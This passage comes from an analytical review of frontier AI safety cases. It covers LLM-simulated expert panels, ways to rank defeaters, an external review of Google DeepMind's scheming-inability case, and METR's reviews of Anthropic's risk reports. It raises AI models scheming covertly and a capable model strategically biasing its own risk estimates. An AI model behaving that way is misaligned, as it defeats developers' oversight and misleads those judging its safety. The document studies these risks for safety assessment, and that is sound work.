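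Lorenz and Fritz also report the accuracy scores that the 2025 experiment lacked. GPT-5.1's overall Brier score was 0.129, which breaks down into 0.163 for the unpredictability of the outcomes, minus 0.040 for the panel's success in distinguishing strong agents from weak ones, plus 0.006 for imperfect calibration. Distinguishing between agents therefore improved the score much more than miscalibration worsened it.

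In another test, they withheld the names of the agents and the benchmark. On one benchmark, CyberGym, the correlation fell from 0.92 to −0.40, so the estimates depended on the evidence. An assessor could weigh the evidence for a leaf claim the same way, by running one panel without the evidence to estimate P(C) and another with it to estimate P(C|E).

These results are much better than any in the original experiment, but the task was also easier than judging a safety claim, because the panellists could place the hidden agent between stronger and weaker ones. On CyberGym, the largest miss came when the hidden agent outperformed every agent they had seen, and a safety case for a new frontier model often requires that kind of extrapolation. The panellists also underestimated their uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.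 Each panel gave only one round of estimates in the benchmark tests, so the good results are not evidence that the Delphi method's feedback helps.

### Roles matter less than models

The 40 roles were supposed to give GPT-4o-mini a range of perspectives. Lorenz and Fritz tested how much roles contribute by rerunning the ransomware study with their own panels. In the first round, different roles on the same model gave answers 2.4 points apart on average, while the same role on different models gave answers 4.8 points apart. After feedback, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. A panel of several models would therefore be more varied than a panel of many roles on one model, and the 40 roles may have agreed mostly because they all used GPT-4o-mini.

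Feedback could make an answer worse. The briefing for one question listed a typical ransom of $550,000 and a 30% chance that the victim would pay. The question was meant to be about the size of a ransom when the victim pays, but four of the five Claude panellists multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. The fifth understood the question as intended and answered $575,000. After a summary described this answer as notably higher than the rest, the panellist cut it to $275,000. Under the 2025 weighting rule, that change would also have reduced the panellist's influence.

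Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning, and a clearer question fixed the problem. This is an advantage over a human panel, which a developer can rarely reconvene. A three-round human Delphi study typically takes three to four months. All the runs that Lorenz and Fritz report cost about $530.

Simulated experts don't always err in the same direction, so an assessor can't correct for their errors by adjusting every estimate the same way. In the ransomware study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates of quantities were lower than the humans'. When Lorenz and Fritz asked how many groups would carry out such attacks with the help of the most capable AI, the estimates were 175 from Claude Opus 4.1's panel, 27 from GPT-5.1's and 30 from the humans.

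Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and listed calibration against known outcomes as a key problem that is still unsolved. They consider comparing different models a higher research priority than comparing prompts, which fits the evidence on roles. They also warn of circularity, because the estimates come from the same kind of system that the assessor is trying to judge. A sufficiently capable model might even bias its estimates strategically. This would clearly matter for the 19% figure for scheming, although there is no sign that GPT-4o-mini did so. Policymakers may also distrust a simulated panel however well it performs, and Jackson and colleagues suggest combining it with human oversight.

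### How well language models forecast now

GPT-4o-mini is a poor guide to what language models can do today. Models' forecasting ability is usually compared on ForecastBench. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. Its strongest human comparison group is superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction.

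The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the gap had narrowed to 0.017. By the summer of 2026, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best systems performed about as well as the superforecasters on ForecastBench.

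The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the difficulty of questions the superforecasters never saw. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving models with a frozen human baseline. The objection is fair, and the institute acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in May 2026, ordinary models on Metaculus were close to the site's combined human forecast but well behind its professional forecasters. That comparison left out systems built for forecasting.

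The main objection to a simulated panel is now that safety claims give forecasters much less to work with than ForecastBench questions do, not that language models lack general forecasting skill. The benchmark's market questions give forecasters the current market price, which sums up what many people believe. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the benchmark's entrants had done worse than the price they were given and that none had reliably beaten it. No market sets a price on whether a developer would switch off a profitable model within a day, so a panel would have to answer without one.

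## Doubts in practice: finding them, ranking them and reviewing a real safety case

A panel can estimate how likely a doubt is to be right only after someone has thought of it, and developers are badly placed to think of doubts about their own systems. Barrett and colleagues describe writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, in which wanting to reach a conclusion affects how people look for and interpret evidence. A developer who hopes to show that a model cannot help hackers may, without being dishonest, pick test tasks that are unlikely to bring out its ability to do so.

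Their answer is to give the developer opponents, as a criminal court does. A defence lawyer argues as strongly as possible for the client, a prosecutor argues the opposite, and the exchange is a fairly reliable way to reach the right verdict. In the same way, the developer's team builds the strongest argument for safety it can, and other people try to break it. The search for defeaters has three stages, and the team revises the case after each one:

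1. The team attacks its own argument. In one exercise, a "pre-mortem", members suppose that the case has failed and look for the most likely reason.
2. Experts from elsewhere in the organisation, who did not help to build the case, look for more defeaters.
3. Outsiders do the same. They might be evaluation organisations, government agencies or independent researchers.

The evidence that outsiders help is mostly anecdotal. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. One participant thought the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

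The court analogy is also imperfect because a court has a judge and a prosecutor who can usually see the evidence, while an AI developer controls most of the evidence about its model and often makes the final decision too. Opposing biases may therefore not cancel out.

### One open doubt outweighs the numbers

An unresolved defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported. This rule applies even if the defeater has been investigated inconclusively, and however high the probabilities are elsewhere in the argument. Suppose an assessor had 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts of the seven-day argument, enough for 95% overall, but had not settled D2, the doubt about whether executives would follow the shutdown procedure. The seven-day claim would still be unsupported, and Barrett and colleagues consider any probability given to an unsupported claim meaningless.

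The rule prevents a high average from hiding a serious gap. It also lets a frivolous doubt delay a sound case, and gives a developer under pressure a reason to drop an awkward doubt quietly.

Better records would help with both problems. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers document defeaters inconsistently and often in ways that are hard to audit. They propose a standard card based on 16 criteria. It records, among other things, who raised the doubt and why, the reasons for prioritising or dismissing it, any remaining risk, and what should prompt another review. They have tried the card on two case studies but have not yet tested it with users.

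### Which doubt to investigate first

Before deployment, the order of investigation mainly affects how much time and work the team wastes. After deployment it also affects safety, because a team that finds a fatal flaw early can take the system offline sooner. Mylius drafted the paper's ranking method, which has three steps:

1. Investigate doubts about the logic of the argument first.
2. Next, take the doubts that would force the largest changes if they proved right, because a large change can make earlier work on smaller doubts useless.
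3. Give each remaining doubt a score, and start with the highest.

The score is

(w_P × P + w_I × I) / (w_E × E)

where P is the probability that the doubt will prove right, I is the gain in confidence in the top-level claim if it proves wrong, and E is the effort needed to settle it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team chooses the three weights. With every weight set to 1, the paper's hypothetical figures give:

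| | D1: attacks go undetected for weeks | D2: executives ignore the shutdown procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (P) | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact (I) | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort (E) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.38 | 0.85 |

The impact figures come from the product method. Refuting D1 is assumed to increase the detection figure from 0.6 to 0.85, which raises the total from 0.17 to 0.25. Refuting D2 raises the shutdown figure from 0.8 to 0.9 and the total from 0.17 to 0.20.

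D1 is more likely to prove right, has more impact and takes less effort, so almost any rule would rank it first. The example therefore cannot show that the formula works. It is also unclear whether D1 should come first. Barrett and colleagues judged that neither doubt affected a reasoning step, but D2 challenges the side-claim that connects the emergency drill to a real shutdown. On a strict reading of the first step, D2 would come first and no score would be needed.

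The formula's effort weight doesn't affect the ranking, because it divides every score by the same number. A team with few staff therefore cannot use it to favour quick investigations. Raising the effort score, E, to a power would work. Suppose one doubt has a numerator of 0.9 and an effort of 0.9, and another has a numerator of 0.4 and an effort of 0.3. The second ranks higher whatever the effort weight (1.33 against 1.00 with a weight of 1), but the first ranks higher if the formula uses the square root of effort (0.95 against 0.73).

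The numerator is also odd because it adds the chance that a doubt proves right to the gain in confidence if it proves wrong, and a doubt cannot prove both. The expected gain in confidence from investigating D1 is (1 − 0.75) × 0.08 = 0.02. Learning that D1 is right has a different benefit because it lets the team repair the system before it does harm. If V is the value of learning that a doubt is right, measured on the same scale as I, a more consistent score would be [P × V + (1 − P) × I] / E. Even this score could give a high rank to a doubt that everyone already expects to prove right, in which case the team should skip the investigation and start on the repair.

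In a full safety case, total confidence would probably be close to zero, so refuting any one doubt would add almost nothing. Impact would therefore hardly affect the ranking, which would depend on probability and effort. Seven of the eight probabilities from the language-model panel were between 62% and 73%, so a small difference in a subjective guess about effort can decide the order. For example, if the team put the effort at 0.6 for the 73% doubt and 0.5 for the 62% doubt, the 62% doubt would come first.

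Barrett and colleagues acknowledge some of the limits. They assume that doubts are independent, although one test might settle two of them, and they advise teams to check how much the weights affect the result. They also leave open whether refuting a doubt should raise confidence or only restore it to its earlier level. If refuting a doubt only restores confidence, the impact figures need a different baseline. The first two steps are sensible advice, but the score adds little to them.

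### Doubts that nobody can remove

Bloomfield and Rushby divide residual doubts into three kinds: those about the coherence of the reasoning, those about the evidence, and those about steps that are logically valid but unsound in the context of use. Barrett and colleagues tentatively add contextual doubt, which comes from circumstances outside the developer's control. For example, somebody else might release a hacking tool that makes an unchanged model much more useful to attackers. The new category overlaps with doubts about the context of use, but it highlights events after deployment, which the developer can only monitor.

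Naming the doubt does not make it easier to assess. Someone still has to estimate the harm from an attack that nobody can yet describe, which is close to judging directly whether the system poses unacceptable cyber risk, the very question the whole argument was supposed to settle. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to withstand or recover from harm that nobody foresaw. That may be the best option available, but much of the resilience would have to come from hospitals, banks and other possible victims. The developer does not control them either, so relying on them raises the contextual doubt again.

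### What the executive sees

An executive who has to approve deployment may have little technical knowledge and little time. For this reader, Barrett and colleagues propose a visual summary with four parts:

- the quality of the evidence
- the quality of the argument
- the degree of scientific agreement
- the calculated confidence

Scientific agreement here means that people with different incentives, such as regulators, have thoroughly reviewed the case. The summary can come with a signed statement in which the evaluator explains the judgement and the doubts considered. Barrett and colleagues also recommend defining "unacceptable risk" in money or lives. They advise writing, for example, "a 10% chance of harm" rather than "a 90% chance of safety", because the positive wording may encourage people to take the risk.

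In their example, the calculated confidence is low, which they expect would rightly lead to questions. But a sound argument with good evidence can score low simply because it has many parts. An executive who does not know this could reject a good case or learn to ignore the fourth part of the summary. Barrett and colleagues recommend trials with the intended readers, which seems essential here.

### The review of Google DeepMind's case

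Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025. It is an inability argument about scheming, which here means covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it had both the stealth of the most capable humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the necessary abilities.

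*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) used Assurance 2.0 to examine that safety case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers had little other contact with the company. Because Bloomfield was involved, this was not an independent test of the method either.

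The reviewers praised the case for being unusually explicit but found serious gaps. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" covered all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment.

They also disputed the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more, though nobody had hidden anything. This is a good counterexample to DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but a weaker one to a claim about deliberate scheming, because the update was an accident. Their other main example, a trading error at Knight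 Capital in 2012, cost about $460 million, which is below their own threshold.

Two reviewers tried to weigh the test results with confirmation theory, which compares how likely the results would be if a claim were true versus false. They found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but its outputs were "not directly useful". The probabilities were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. More precise arithmetic also could not settle the main disputes, which were whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use. The team therefore graded the evidence in words, as moderate support for the claim that the model lacked the abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in deployment.

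The reviewers stopped before assessing confidence, because they thought that step was most valuable once a case was logically sound and its defeaters had been dealt with. DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself but had not quantified the remaining risk or explained why it was acceptable. The review is good evidence that the method helps outsiders find faults in a real argument, but it did not test the confidence calculations.

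The review was also one-sided. The reviewers deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, and there was almost no argument in its defence. They also applied the standards of a deployment decision to what may have been a research exercise. They say that closer contact with DeepMind would have let them reject the case quickly, on grounds they had found very early, and ask for the missing information. That would have saved much of the four person-months.

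### A target without a confidence assessment

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that a polished safety case, perhaps partly written by AI, no longer shows that anyone understands the risks. They want decision-makers to state what they understand, what they take on trust from others, and whether the gaps matter. Tests would check whether decision-makers can explain the case, challenge it and predict how it would change. The team devised such tests but did not give them to anyone.

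In their worked example, a fictional company called RobotCorp wants a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. DeepMind's safety case is of little use to RobotCorp because it covers only deployment inside Google and has unresolved defeaters. Its threshold for harm is also far too high for RobotCorp, which wants to avoid any death and any loss above $10 million.

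RobotCorp's top-level claim was that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months was below 1 in 10,000. The team allotted half of this probability to human malice and a quarter each to mistakes and scheming. The claim includes a probability, as suggested earlier, but the team recorded as an open defeater that nobody had derived the target or assessed confidence in it. The team considered the case too immature for that.

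The omission matters because even a small chance that the argument is wrong can push the overall risk far above such a low target. Suppose confidence in the argument is 95%, and the risk is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is right but 1 in 100 if it is wrong. The overall risk is then about 6 in 10,000, six times the target. The team acknowledged that the case was not ready and changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on controls and evidence. This change is probably the most useful result of the exercise.

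### Wider criticism of AI safety cases

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan raise a more basic complaint from the older safety industries, that AI safety cases concentrate on tests just before deployment. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design and use, and tests are only part of the evidence. They argue that AI safety cases need a systematic hazard analysis and evidence from the system's whole life. They also point out that the cyber template supports its claim about novel attacks with evidence but no argument. Barrett and colleagues partly filled that gap by expanding this branch into the seven-day example, though their expansion covers only events after release.

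According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that building a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development. This answers his point about evidence better than his point about reasoning, because a team can gather evidence for years and still be looking for reasons to deploy.

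Companies may also never make high-assurance cases for very capable systems. Current tests could not rule out scheming with much confidence, and a company that paused for years until it could do so would fall behind its competitors. A rule that applied to every company would reduce this competitive pressure, but companies would still lack the evidence they need.

### Confidence in words

In the meantime, Anthropic's published reports express confidence in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely". The four claims that support this use weaker terms, either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four weaker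 findings can justify a stronger one if they are largely independent, but much less so if they share a flaw, and readers cannot tell which is the case from the words alone.

These phrases describe the risk, not confidence in the argument. The evaluation organisation METR assessed the argument separately in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They thought the claim was probably true but the argument for it was weak, and they did not need a number to make that distinction.

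Their confidence also depended on what they were allowed to see. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

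As far as the safety-case literature shows, developers have no common standard for assessing or reporting confidence. Barrett and colleagues knew of no such guidelines in February 2025 and recommended that someone write them. In March 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* still found that frontier AI lacked the established regulations and standards that other industries derive their safety requirements from, though neither paper is a survey of AI law.

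Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers can often avoid calculating confidence, because their standards set the amount of safety work according to the level of risk. Frontier AI developers have to decide for themselves how much safety work is enough. As a modest substitute, the reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend that outsiders ask the developer how confident it is or, failing that, which parts of the case it considers weakest. Ideally, outsiders should form their own view before they read the answer.
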